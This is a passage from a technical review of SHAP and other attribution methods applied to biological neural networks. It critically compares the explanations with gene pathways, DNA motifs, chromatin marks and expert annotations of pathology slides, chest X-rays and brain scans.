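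SHAP methods that score each pixel separately benefit less from this, because their top genes can be scattered across the image. Comparing explainers by enrichment therefore favours the coarser one, whether or not it is more faithful. KernelSHAP on superpixels would benefit in the same way as Grad-CAM.

An analyst can correct for the layout by comparing the highlighted patch with random patches:

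1. Mark the pixels whose genes are on the list, and keep their shape.
2. Move the whole shape to a random place in the grid, rotating or flipping it if it still fits.
3. Run the same enrichment analysis on the genes that it now covers.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the enrichment is at least as strong as in the original list.

The analyst needs to choose the pathways in advance. If the analyst would accept any pathway with a link to myeloma, the same rule has to apply to the random patches. A small grid also limits the test, because many of the random patches overlap. Training networks on shuffled labels, as in the earlier test for a gene list, takes longer but produces patches with realistic shapes and positions.

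Enrichment analysis of a picture also has to compare against the right set of genes. Single-cell studies usually keep only the most variable genes, which are already rich in certain functions. If a pathway contains 200 of 20,000 genes, and 100 of them are among the 2,000 that the analyst keeps, a random list of 40 genes would contain 0.4 pathway members on average when drawn from the whole genome, but two when drawn from the 2,000. Comparing the second list with the whole genome would make it appear fivefold enriched, even though it was chosen at random.

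### Redundant genes

Even a faithful list of genes covers only part of the relevant biology if many other genes carry the same information. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling by statistical and machine learning approaches*, tested this with integrated gradients, the method that GradientExplainer extends. They trained several kinds of model on five cancer datasets, ranked the genes, and retrained the models on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked genes. None of these models took images as input, but the redundancy is in the expression data, so it would affect an image network too.

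One dataset contained 1,384 samples of breast tumours and healthy breast tissue, with 14,373 genes. For most models, the top 10 genes matched the performance of the full set. The 100 lowest-ranked genes were also enough, and random genes gave results in between. About 90% of the genes differed significantly between tumours and healthy tissue, so even a list of only differentially expressed genes would contain just 1.1 times as many of them as a random list. Some of the healthy samples came from a different collection, so technical differences may account for part of that 90%.

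The redundancy also affected trained networks. With a simple network on the breast data, Bontonou and colleagues could mask about 90% of the genes, starting with the lowest-ranked, without disturbing its predictions. Masking only the top 10% did not disturb them either. In the other models trained on these data, masking all the genes identified as important did disturb the predictions.

In a 2011 paper cited by Bontonou and colleagues, Venet, Dumont and Detours found that most random gene signatures are significantly associated with breast cancer outcome. Researchers who report that their top genes predict a disease therefore need to show that random gene sets of the same size predict it less well.

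Different methods also selected different genes from the same data, and those genes were enriched for different gene sets. The largest difference was between the learning methods and the statistical tests. On the breast data, rankings from differential expression tests had a correlation of about 0.9 with a simple measure of the difference between the two classes, while the simple network's rankings had a correlation of about 0.45 with the same measure.

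When the researchers retrained that type of network on a few genes, it did better with genes chosen by a differential expression test than with genes chosen from its own attributions. They suggest that the network reaches nearly perfect accuracy so early in training that it never needs the most strongly affected genes. If so, a poor match with differential expression is not evidence that an attribution is wrong, because the attribution may correctly reflect a network that uses weaker markers.

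A gene's absence from the top of a SHAP list is therefore very weak evidence that it has no role in the disease. Bontonou and colleagues consider the top-ranked genes potential biomarkers, but conclude that such rankings do not yet clearly identify the underlying pathways.

### Labels and models that contain the answer

High agreement can also come from how researchers defined the labels. In *Transformation of Biological Networks into Images via Semantic Cartography*, Mostafa, Xing and Islam (2025) turned each node of a biological network into a picture and classified the pictures with a convolutional network. In two of their tasks, each node was a gene. The picture included the gene's average expression in every tissue, and the label was the tissue with the highest average. SHAP assigned the most importance to the matching tissue. It therefore recovered a known rule, but this did not reveal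 any biology, since anyone could read the label directly from the input.

For genes labelled "whole blood", SHAP also gave positive scores to expression in the spleen. Mostafa and colleagues attribute this to the shared origin of blood and immune cells. But each gene is labelled with the tissue where its expression is highest, so higher expression in the spleen can never make the label "whole blood". The association between the two tissues is real biology, but the network more likely learned to use spleen expression as a correlated clue to the label.

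In another task, the network assigned mouse cells to 55 types. SHAP highlighted *Cd79a* in B cells and the albumin gene in liver cells, both classic markers. Oulas and colleagues note that researchers usually identify the cell types in single-cell data by their marker genes. Some of the genes SHAP recovered may therefore have helped define the labels. Mostafa and colleagues also computed SHAP values only for the 1,000 or so most variable genes, which probably include many markers.

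Filtering the genes can also guarantee agreement. In *CPTCs Drive Somatic‐Visceral Communication via the Wnt Axis in Somatic Mechanotherapy* (2026), the researchers kept only differentially expressed genes with a positive DeepSHAP score, then ran enrichment analysis. They call this more conservative than using differential expression alone. The resulting list is shorter, but every gene on it is differentially expressed by definition, so the match is not evidence for SHAP.

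A better safeguard is to write down the expected biology before running any model. Serna-Aguilera, Jindal and colleagues (2026) did this in *GRAFT* for thale cress, a plant that geneticists often study. They predicted five traits from gene expression, including leaf area and two measures of photosynthesis, and ranked the genes with GradientSHAP. They had already listed the relevant GO terms for each trait, and their score was the share of those terms that were enriched among the top genes. Their models took lists and graphs of genes rather than images, but the same score would work for a gene grid.

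The best average score for any model and trait was 0.12, meaning that the top genes recovered about 12% of the expected terms. The models that scored best had an advantage because their design connected all genes that share a GO term. Scores also varied widely between test rounds, which is unsurprising with only 23 usable plants.

Serna-Aguilera and colleagues also compared the top genes with differentially expressed genes. HConv and HyperGCN, which both used the GO connections, had almost the same prediction error on every trait. However, the overlap between top genes and differentially expressed genes was highly significant for HConv, with p-values from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-28}$, and no better than chance for HyperGCN. The researchers conclude that accuracy and biological match can vary independently.

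Both models may have learned little, however. Their errors were close to 1 for traits as different as leaf area in pixels and leaf temperature, which suggests that the researchers had rescaled every trait to a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, predicting the average for every plant also gives an error of about 1. If the traits were rescaled this way, HConv's top genes matched known biology very well even though the model could barely predict the traits.

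## Comparison with known DNA motifs and chromatin marks

A network that takes DNA as input allows a stricter comparison with known biology than one that takes gene expression. A high-scoring stretch of DNA has to match the motif of a regulatory protein almost letter by letter, whereas a gene matches a pathway by appearing on a list, and in tissue data a large share of all genes can appear on such a list. Chromatin marks have no comparable catalogue of known patterns, so researchers mostly check whether a mark scores highly in the part of the gene where they expect it to matter.

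### Scores for single bases

The shuffled DNA sequences that DeepSHAP uses as a background are usually dinucleotide shuffles, which keep the count of every pair of neighbouring letters. This preserves the number of CG pairs, which cells can methylate. *deep lift shap*, a reference page for the DNA analysis package tangermeme, lists a default of 20 shuffles per sequence.

Replacing a letter changes two cells of the one-hot grid, so a base's score is the multiplier of its letter minus the multiplier of the letter at the same position in the shuffled copy. If the multipliers at one position are 0.6 for A, 0.1 for C, 0.2 for G and 0.1 for T, and the sequence has an A there, the A scores 0.5 against a copy with C or T, 0.4 against a copy with G, and 0 against a copy that also has A. The average is 0.35 if the four letters appear equally often at that position across the copies and the multipliers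 stay the same.

The same subtraction gives each absent letter a hypothetical score, −0.15 for C and T and −0.05 for G, so G would be the least harmful substitute. These scores are estimates because changing the letter could also change the multipliers.

### Grouping high-scoring stretches into motifs

Single bases are hard to interpret, so analysts look for patterns that recur across many sequences. One approach is to inspect the windows of the network's first layer, but a network often spreads one motif over several of them. DeepSHAP scores combine information from the whole network, and TF-MoDISco uses this to recover complete motifs. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe the main steps:

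1. Add up the scores in a short window that slides along each sequence.
2. Compare the totals with those expected from noise, which come either from shuffled sequences or from a curve fitted to the low scores. Keep the windows that stand out, with some flanking bases. The developers call these stretches seqlets.
3. Measure how similar the seqlets are, using hypothetical as well as actual scores. Two binding sites that differ by a letter can then still match if the network would accept either letter.
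4. Cluster similar seqlets and combine each cluster into a motif.

In the version that Shrikumar and colleagues describe, if fewer than 3% of windows stand out from the noise at the second step, the software by default lowers the threshold until 3% pass. It can therefore produce seqlets even for a network that has learned nothing, so seqlets are evidence of learning only if they form clear motifs.

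Analysts then usually compare the motifs with a database such as JASPAR, using the program TOMTOM to calculate how likely each match is to arise by chance. The choice of database entries can make this comparison too lenient. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* scored several motif-finding methods against a set of "relevant" motifs. The researchers built the set by pooling the top matches from all the methods and keeping those with support in the literature, so a motif that every method missed could not lower any method's score.

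### Motifs in CLIPNET

In *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling*, He and Danko applied these steps to CLIPNET, a set of nine convolutional networks that predict where cells start to transcribe DNA and how much. They trained it on measurements from white blood cell lines from 58 people. The input is a 4 by 1,000 grid whose entries are 0, 1 or 2, because each person has two copies of most stretches of DNA. On chromosomes held out of training, the predicted and measured profiles had a median correlation of 0.76. For comparison, the correlation was 0.91 between repeat experiments and 0.21 when the average profile was used as every prediction.

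He and Danko ran DeepSHAP separately on the two outputs, using 100 shuffled regulatory sequences as the background, and averaged the scores over the nine networks.

| Output explained | Seqlets | Motifs | Two of the most frequent motifs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of transcription | 116,351 | 62 | ETS (15,451 seqlets), SP/KLF (7,588) |
| Position of the start | 132,121 | 100 | CA initiator (23,739), downstream promoter region (16,212) |

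The start position depended on the initiator, a short DNA pattern at the start site, as well as the TATA box about 25 bases before it and the downstream promoter region about 25 bases after it. Transcription factors that activate genes, such as the ETS and SP/KLF families, had much lower scores for the start position than for the amount of transcription. He and Danko therefore proposed that activators mainly set how much a cell transcribes, while the elements around the start site determine where transcription begins.

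TOMTOM compares only the letters of the motifs, so their locations provide a further check. Most activator motifs lay upstream of the transcription start, often by about 50 bases, consistent with earlier binding studies. He and Danko also compared the scores with published structures of the proteins that begin transcription, assembled on an artificial promoter. The TATA box was within 5 ångströms of the protein that binds it in all three structures. The end of the downstream region, which also scored highly, was consistently within 5 ångströms of the protein complex.

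In promoters, the analysis also produced many loose CG-rich patterns that did not resemble any established binding motif. They could reflect real biology, the general composition of promoters, or the choice of background.

### Why a motif match is stronger evidence than a gene list

A random gene has a good chance of being differentially expressed in some tissue, but a particular seven-letter DNA sequence occurs by chance at only about one position in 16,000. If thousands of high-scoring stretches from different parts of the genome share the same seven letters, the match is very unlikely to be accidental.

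The comparison is also more independent. CLIPNET was trained on DNA and transcription measurements, without a list of motifs, whereas databases such as JASPAR draw on experiments that measure which sequences a protein binds. The comparison is less independent for a network trained on protein-binding data, because the database entry may come from similar or even the same experiments.

Regulatory DNA contains many binding sites, and ordinary motif-finding programs can discover many of them without a neural network. A clustering program might also find some in randomly chosen stretches of promoters. Motifs found in high-attribution regions therefore support the attributions only if they disappear when the analyst randomises the network's weights or shuffles the training labels.

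### Gradients outside the set of valid sequences

Some errors in DNA attributions come from the one-hot encoding. The four cells in a column always add up to 1, so valid columns lie on a flat surface, called a simplex, in four-dimensional space. Training determines the network's output for valid sequences but not for points off this surface. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) showed that gradients often point partly off the surface, which adds noise to attribution maps.

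For example, suppose a network's gradient at one position equals the four multipliers used above. A second network adds the term $0.5(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$ to the first network's output. That term is zero for every valid sequence, so the two networks make identical predictions, but their gradients differ.

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the original network | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
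| Gradient with the extra term | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Either gradient after correction | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The correction subtracts the average of the four gradients at each position $l$ from the gradient for each letter $a$:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} G_{l,b}$$

Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the surface that contains the valid sequences. The angle exceeded 30° at about 20% to 40% of positions (39% would be expected if gradients pointed in random directions), 45° at 10% to 20% (18% expected), and 60° at 5% to 15% (6% expected). Training therefore often does little to align the gradients with this surface, although many of the large angles occur where the scores are too low to matter.

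On simulated sequences with known motifs, the correction consistently improved the maps from four gradient methods, including expected gradients, the method GradientExplainer uses. On real data, the corrected maps usually showed cleaner motifs, but Majdandzic and colleagues judged this by eye. They recommend always applying the correction but warn that it removes only this source of noise.

DeepSHAP avoids the error in this example if the background consists of valid sequences. When the sequence has A and the shuffled copy has C, the score is 0.5 both for the original network (0.6 − 0.1) and with the extra term (1.1 − 0.6). An all-zero baseline has no second letter to subtract, so the scores are 0.6 and 1.1. In silico mutagenesis also avoids the error because it compares only valid sequences.

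### The choice of shuffled sequences

With a single shuffled sequence as the reference, about a quarter of the bases score zero because the shuffled sequence has the same letter at that position. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* demonstrates this on a random sequence containing two identical copies of a motif for AP-1, a group of activators. With one shuffle, several bases in one copy scored zero. As the number of shuffles rose to 50, the scores of the two copies became more alike, and each further increase changed them less. An analyst can therefore add shuffles until the scores stop changing much.

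Using more shuffles cannot correct for an unsuitable background. Shuffling the sequence being explained preserves its composition, which largely hides any effect composition has. CLIPNET's background came from other regulatory sequences, so CG pairs could get credit in a promoter unusually rich in them. This may be one reason for CLIPNET's many CG-rich patterns. *TPCAV*, a method that tests whether genomic networks use particular concepts, uses 10 random regions of the genome instead of shuffled DNA, so any difference from typical DNA can contribute to the attributions.

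The tutorial also tries an all-zero reference and concludes that nobody really knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate them. A motif that keeps a high score with several reasonable references is better supported than one whose score depends on a particular reference.

### When two programs give different scores

DeepSHAP has to apply the rescale rule at every nonlinear step of a network. Most programs list the steps that need the rule and treat all others as linear. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* uses a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to show what happens when a nonlinear step is missing from the list.

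For the predicted amount of binding, tangermeme and Captum gave the same scores, with sums correct to about seven decimal places. The calculation for the predicted shape of the binding signal included a custom nonlinear step, and the sums were wrong by 0.66 to 1.40. Adding the step to the list corrected them.

The faulty scores still looked convincing. For the strong motif AGATAAG, the faulty and correct maps highlighted nearly the same letters, but the faulty scores were much too high. The faulty map also highlighted the weaker motif GATAA, which the correct map did not show. A recognisable motif is therefore not evidence that the software worked properly, and TF-MoDISco could count such false sites along with real ones.

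In this test, tangermeme displayed a warning and Captum did not. The result may apply only to older versions, because Captum has since added another DeepLIFT rule to its source code. With any program, the analyst should check the sum for each sequence and reference separately. This check has to come before any correction that projects the scores onto the letters, because the projected scores no longer have to add up. Rounding on a graphics processor typically causes errors of 0.001 or less, while a missing nonlinear step usually causes errors above 0.01.

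### SEAM

TF-MoDISco cuts attribution scores into short stretches, which discards most information about how several sites work together. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAM to study the whole arrangement of sites at one location. SEAM usually makes 100,000 copies of a sequence with about 10% of the bases mutated in each, computes a DeepSHAP map for each copy, and clusters the maps. Each cluster represents one way the network arrives at a prediction.

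To find which bases define a cluster, SEAM calculates how much each position varies within it:

$$H = -\sum_{b} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of the cluster's sequences that have letter $b$ at that position. With a mutation rate of 10%, a position that makes no difference keeps its original letter 90% of the time, which gives 0.63 bits. A value near 0 means the cluster's mechanism requires a particular letter. A value well above 0.63 means the cluster's sequences have lost the same site, which can happen through different mutations.

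In one fruit fly enhancer (DNA that raises a gene's activity), a single mutation turned an AP-1 site into a site for the repressor TTK, and the predicted activity fell drastically. In another cluster, two mutations moved the AP-1 site by three bases with little effect on activity.

At the promoter of the human gene *PIK3R3*, Seitz and colleagues applied SEAM to CLIPNET with a lower mutation rate of 1%. Two mutations together created a CAAT box, another activating motif, which raised the predicted transcription and reversed its direction. Either mutation alone had little effect. An initiator already present in the original sequence contributed only when the CAAT box was close to it. A DeepSHAP map of the original sequence could not have shown this, because the initiator contributed nothing there. At the promoter of the cancer gene *MYC*, SEAM recovered previously described interactions and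 found mutations predicted to move the start of transcription.

SEAM also separates the scores of individual binding sites from a diffuse background that hardly changes when the sequence mutates. This background is part of the attribution map, unlike the reference sequences that DeepSHAP uses. At the promoter of the human gene *PPIF*, the background followed GC content, and subtracting it made the known motifs clearer. Networks trained on two measurements of open chromatin, ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, had very similar backgrounds. Seitz and colleagues conclude that the background probably reflects real properties of DNA. The agreement makes it less likely that the background comes from an error in one assay, but both networks could have learned a bias that the two assays share.

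All these mechanisms are a network's predictions. SEAM shows which mutations would be worth testing, but laboratory experiments are needed to establish whether they have the same effect in a cell.

### What a motif match leaves open

A motif match does not show that a protein binds the site in a given cell. Almost all cells in a body have the same DNA, but they differ in which proteins they contain and which regions of the DNA are accessible. At the *PPIF* promoter, networks trained on the leukaemia cell line K562 gave a high score to a site for the protein KLF5, while a network trained on another line, THP-1, did not. The sequence, and therefore the database match, was the same in both cases.

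A match also does not identify the protein with certainty, because related proteins bind similar motifs. He and Danko report thousands of ETS sites, but the ETS family has many members. When they studied the positions of IRF4 and SP1, they kept only sites that had both a strong motif and measured binding in the same cell type, which left 283 sites for IRF4 and 2,120 for SP1.

A recurring pattern can even be an artifact of the measurement. ATAC-seq uses an enzyme, Tn5, that prefers to cut at some sequences, and a network can learn this preference. ChromBPNet, the network used at the *PPIF* promoter, corrects for it with an extra network trained on regions without a strong signal (van Hilten, Katz and colleagues, 2024, *Designing interpretable deep learning applications for functional genomics*).

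Two perfect matches to the same motif can have very different effects, depending on the sequence around them. *Explainable AI–Guided Virtual Experiments Reveal How DNA Sequence Context Shapes Gene Regulation* placed identical arrangements of motifs in different surrounding sequences and recorded the enhancer's predicted activity. The surrounding sequence sometimes accounted for most of that activity, especially for housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells need. Motifs had a stronger influence in enhancers for developmental genes.

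He and Danko compared CLIPNET's predictions with the observed effects of 2,057 natural genetic variants associated with the amount of transcription. The correlation was 0.48, so the predictions accounted for about 23% of the variation. The measure combined changes in amount and position into a single magnitude, so it did not test whether CLIPNET predicted an increase or a decrease. Some of the variants may only lie near the ones that cause the change, which would lower the correlation even if CLIPNET's predictions were right.

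### Chromatin marks in fungi

A strong chromatin mark signal can produce a high SHAP value even if the network is no more sensitive to that mark than to others. *Hybrid CNN and multi-head attention model for analyzing epigenetic mechanisms* (Weinstock, Schambach and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAPLE, which predicts from histone marks whether a fungal gene has high or low expression. Its input is the signal of each mark in a 5,000-base window around the start of the gene, averaged over every 100 bases. MAPLE combines convolutional layers with attention and achieved up to 80% accuracy within a species and 77% on a species it was not trained on.

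Weinstock and colleagues applied GradientExplainer to a small set of genes. For three of them, two forms of H3K4 methylation, a mark on the histone H3, strongly influenced the prediction of high expression when found near the start of the gene. H3K27me3 and H3K36me3 had little influence anywhere in the window. The H3K4 result fits known biology, since H3K4 methylation generally accompanies active genes. The researchers had also found this association in their own data using a simpler statistical model.

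In the same three genes, H3K4 methylation had tall peaks near the start, while the signals of the less influential marks were smaller and noisier. Because GradientExplainer multiplies gradients by the signal's difference from the baseline, a mark 20 units above its baseline scores ten times as high as a mark 2 units above its own, even if the gradients are the same.

Unlike signal height, SHAP gives the direction of the effect, and it would score a tall peak close to zero if the peak had little effect on the network's output. But three genes in which the highest scores coincide with the tallest peaks cannot show how much the network's learned weights contribute to the scores. A better test would compare many genes, including some with tall H3K4 peaks and low expression, and check whether SHAP predicts the effect of deleting a mark better than the mark's height does. Dividing each score by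 the signal's difference from the baseline would also give an average sensitivity, though comparing sensitivities between marks would first require putting their signals on a common scale.

Within a species, the height of the signal near the start may be almost enough for accurate prediction. For *Neurospora crassa*, a bread mould, decision trees and random forests reached 93% to 95% accuracy from the average of each mark over just 200 bases. Across species, such simple models averaged only 55% to 63% accuracy. MAPLE must therefore use information that transfers better, and SHAP could be more useful there, for identifying that information. Weinstock and colleagues found similar influential regions near the start in some of the genes they explained across species, but that alone does not show whether the signal's shape or its height matters.

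They also searched the DNA under the high-scoring regions for motifs. A network trained on *N. crassa* and one trained on the plant pathogen *Fusarium graminearum* shared between 36% and 58% of their top motifs, depending on the mark and the number of motifs. One shared motif belongs to the GATA family of transcription factors.

MAPLE never received the DNA sequence, so it cannot have recognised these motifs in its input. They occur where the influential marks are. The overlap was similar for genes that the networks classified correctly and incorrectly, as would be expected if promoters in both species contain many of the same motifs. Searching random regions at the same distances from the starts of genes would show whether the high-scoring regions share more motifs than other promoter DNA does.

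## Comparison with expert annotation in microscopy, pathology and scans

Individual pixels can't be looked up in a database as genes and DNA motifs can, so for real images researchers compare attributions with expert annotations. These might be a pathologist's outline of a tumour on a slide or a radiologist's outline of fluid on a chest X-ray. The researchers train a network to predict the diagnosis without using the outlines, compute an attribution for each image, and measure how far the highest-scoring pixels overlap with the outline. This tests plausibility, because the outline marks where the expert sees the disease, but the network may rely on other parts of the image.

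### Scoring overlap

The most common score is intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ is the set of pixels selected by their attributions and $B$ is the set inside the expert's outline, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the outline covers 100 pixels, and 60 of the 100 highest-scoring pixels fall inside it. The two sets cover 140 pixels in total, so the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. If the analyst selects the top 200 pixels instead and 80 fall inside, the selection covers more of the lesion but the IoU drops to 80/220, or 0.36.

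The IoU expected by chance depends on the size of the lesion. If the outline and the selected pixels each cover 1% of the picture, random pixels give an IoU of about 0.005. If each covers 40%, random pixels give 0.25. Random pixels are also too weak a control for scans, because an organ is always in roughly the same place. A better control is the average outline from other patients, which does not use the scan being explained.

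Rashid and colleagues avoid choosing a single cut-off by calculating the IoU for every possible share of selected pixels. They report the highest value and the area under the curve. The highest value is a best case, because finding it requires the expert's outline. The area depends strongly on lesion size. A perfect ranking, which places every lesion pixel above every other pixel, has an area of 0.28 if the lesion covers 10% of the picture and 0.57 if it covers 40%.

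### The unit of attribution

Pathologists recognise cells and glands, so a score for a cell is easier for them to interpret than scores for its pixels. Adding up a cell's pixel scores can give a different result from scoring the cell as one feature. In the Partition explainer's example, $f = abc$, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3. If $a$ and $b$ are pixels in one cell and $c$ is in another, the first cell's pixel scores add up to 2/3, but each cell scores 1/2 as a single feature. Adding up pixel scores can therefore favour larger cells.

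#### Searching by quadrants

*h-Shap*, the method from *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, searches large pictures for small objects:

1. Divide the picture into four quadrants and treat each as a feature.
2. Run the network on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quadrants, which gives exact Shapley values for the four.
3. Discard every quadrant whose value is not above a threshold.
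4. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and repeat the calculation inside it, with everything outside it hidden. Stop at a minimum size and give all the surviving pieces equal scores.

For example, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image contains 1,024 pieces of 32 by 32 pixels. If only one piece contains an infected cell, h-Shap finds it in five rounds of 16 runs, or 80 in total.

The method assumes that a picture is positive as soon as any part of it is positive. If this holds and the pieces are small enough, the final scores are the exact Shapley values. If it doesn't hold, h-Shap can miss the evidence entirely. Suppose a network detects a disease only when an image contains two types of cell, one in the top left quadrant and one in the bottom right. Both quadrants score 0.5 in the first round. In the second round, h-Shap hides everything outside the quadrant it is searching, so the two types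 never appear together. Every piece then scores zero, and the search returns no regions.

Malaria in a blood smear fits the assumption well, since one infected cell is enough for a diagnosis. The researchers used 1,328 smears with boxes drawn around the cells. They trained a network to recognise smears that contained at least one trophozoite, a growing stage of the parasite, and explained 112 positive smears that it had classified correctly. Measured by F1 score, h-Shap's maps matched the boxes better than those from LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP's Gradient, Deep and Partition explainers. Only Grad-CAM was faster than h-Shap.

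However, the scoring probably favoured h-Shap. A pixel counted as highlighted if its score was above one millionth. Each smear has 1.92 million pixels, so a total score of 1 spread evenly would give each pixel about half a millionth. In a map that scores every pixel, small random errors could therefore push many irrelevant pixels above the threshold, whereas h-Shap discards weak areas before the comparison. Comparing h-Shap with the same number of top-scoring pixels from each of the other methods would show how much of its advantage came from this threshold.

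h-Shap's map broke down when the minimum piece size was 5 by 5 pixels, because the network could not recognise a parasite from such a small fragment of a cell. The researchers suggest trying a series of decreasing sizes to detect this failure. They also propose shifting the grid and averaging the results to correct for cells that straddle the border between quadrants.

#### Following edges in the picture

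ShapBPT, by Rashid and colleagues, uses regions that follow the picture's own edges. The software starts with every pixel as a separate region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$d = r^2 \cdot A \cdot \sqrt{P}$$

Here $r^2$ is the sum of the squared ranges of red, green and blue in the region that the merger would create, and $A$ and $P$ are that region's area and perimeter. The software merges areas of similar colour first, which produces a tree of regions. It then works down the tree from the whole picture, dividing credit as the Partition explainer does and concentrating on the regions with the highest scores.

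Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on everyday photographs, faces and damaged hazelnuts, where its maps generally overlapped with the drawn outlines better than the Partition explainer's did. This advantage could arise partly because ShapBPT's regions follow visible edges, so they tend to match outlines drawn along the same edges whatever the network uses. To address this, the researchers also explained an artificial model whose output was the share of the object's pixels left visible. The correct answer for this model is the whole object, and ShapBPT again beat the Partition explainer with the same number of runs. ShapBPT therefore finds an object more efficiently when a model uses the whole of it. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may use only part of the object or a correlated clue.

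They did not test the colour-merging method on tissue or scans. In the most common tissue stain, nuclei are purple and most of the surrounding material is pink, so merging by colour may join pink areas of neighbouring cells before it joins a nucleus to the rest of its own cell.

#### Shapes as features

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) gives each region a description as well as a score. At every brightness level, the software finds the connected areas that are darker or brighter than that level and fills any holes in them. It sorts these shapes by area and drops any that overlap by more than half with a shape already kept. KernelSHAP then treats the remaining shapes as features and replaces hidden ones with mid-grey.

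Each shape gets one of eight sizes and a label such as "circle" or "elongated". Simple rules can assign the labels, such as calling a shape elongated if its bounding rectangle is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide. A small circle means the same thing in every picture, so an analyst can check whether a network generally relies on small circles to recognise a class. This is impossible with pixel positions on microscope slides.

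These summaries need checking before a biologist relies on them. Prabhakaran and colleagues write that rectangles were the leading shape for 46% of street signs in their photographs, but the table they cite gives 10%.

One of their five datasets was TissueMNIST, a collection of microscope images in eight classes. They compared explainers using insertion tests, where higher scores are better, and deletion tests, where lower scores are better.

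| TissueMNIST, average of three networks | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 0.820 | 0.144 |
| Partition explainer's regions | 0.552 | 0.143 |
| ShapBPT | 0.452 | 0.139 |
| KernelSHAP on superpixels | 0.445 | 0.157 |

MorphoSHAP's large lead on insertion may come from how Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the test. They inserted parts of the image in each method's own units, which for MorphoSHAP are whole shapes. If a picture has ten shapes and the first covers 60% of it, inserting that shape restores 60% of the pixels in one step out of ten, whereas inserting the top tenth of a pixel ranking restores only 10%. MorphoSHAP also leaves any background outside the shapes visible. Inserting equal areas would make the comparison fairer. The researchers used no expert outlines, so the test doesn't show whether the shapes correspond to structures that a pathologist would recognise.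 They expect MorphoSHAP to do less well when a network relies on fine texture, which is often important in tissue.

Volunteers liked the maps from both new methods. Twenty people ranked ShapBPT first 51% of the time and the Partition explainer first 6% of the time. Another group of 43 chose MorphoSHAP as the easiest to interpret in 60% of trials. Both groups judged everyday photographs, and a preference for tidy shapes does not show that a map is faithful.

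#### Cells, glands and tissue regions

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) describe SHAP on raw pixels as noisy and sometimes biologically implausible. They recommend defining its features as cells, glands or tissue regions. They consider SHAP best suited to models whose inputs already have a biological meaning, such as cell densities or gland counts.

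In some systems, a program finds the cells and a model makes a prediction from measurements of them. SHAP can then give the density of immune cells its own score. But the explanation covers only the model. If the program mistakes a fold in the tissue for a cluster of immune cells, SHAP will still attribute the prediction to immune cells.

Innani and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which an overlap score can conflate. They use the term "causal validity" for whether a highlighted area influences the model's prediction, not whether it shows a cause of the disease. To test this, they recommend blurring the area, filling it with neighbouring tissue or changing its stain, rather than covering it with a solid block of colour, which would not appear in a real slide.

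They also recommend reporting at least one gradient method and one perturbation method, and treating disagreement between them as informative. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods make different errors. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients both multiply by the difference from a baseline, so their agreement would be weak evidence against errors from that step.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists

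*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared several explainers with radiologists on the same images. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions. Because even experts do not draw identical outlines, three other radiologists marked the same images to provide a human standard for the heat maps. The study measured intersection over union (IoU) and hit rate, which is how often a map's highest point falls inside the outline.

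The seven methods compared with radiologists included Grad-CAM, occlusion and two relatives of SHAP (DeepLIFT and integrated gradients), but not SHAP itself. Grad-CAM generally located the conditions best, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small findings and those with complex shapes.

Grad-CAM's coarse patches may have helped it on this test. A radiologist outlines an enlarged heart as a whole, so a large smooth patch over it scores well. As with the artificial lesions, a faithful map would score badly if the network used only part of the outlined area, such as the heart's left border.

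The comparison with radiologists tests whether a heat map can show a doctor where a finding is, and the methods fell short on that test. It can't show which method best reflects the network, because the network's task didn't require finding the whole outline.

### Brain scans and known disease regions

Alzheimer's disease shrinks brain tissue gradually and leaves no clear border for an expert to draw. Researchers therefore compare heat maps with the places where earlier studies have found shrinkage. In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns reported in a large meta-analysis of neuroimaging studies* (2023), Wang, Honnorat and colleagues compared heat maps with a reference map that combined 77 studies. Those studies had used voxel-based morphometry (VBM), a statistical comparison of tissue volume at each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, of the brain.

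Integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the network's layers, all overlapped with the reference map better than patterns from a simpler linear model did. Integrated gradients did best. The 77 studies behind the map did not use the scans that had trained the network, so the match could not come from chance patterns in one group of patients. But the disease is associated with widespread shrinkage, and a network could diagnose it correctly from a few regions without using the rest.

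Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, used more reliable labels from autopsies. They collected brain scans of 950 people who were later autopsied, and trained networks to predict six types of damage, including abnormal amyloid and tau proteins. Doctors can confuse the causes of dementia in a living patient, so autopsy labels remove an important source of error. But a label records only whether a person had abnormal tau, not where it affected the scan, so the labels do not provide a correct heat map.

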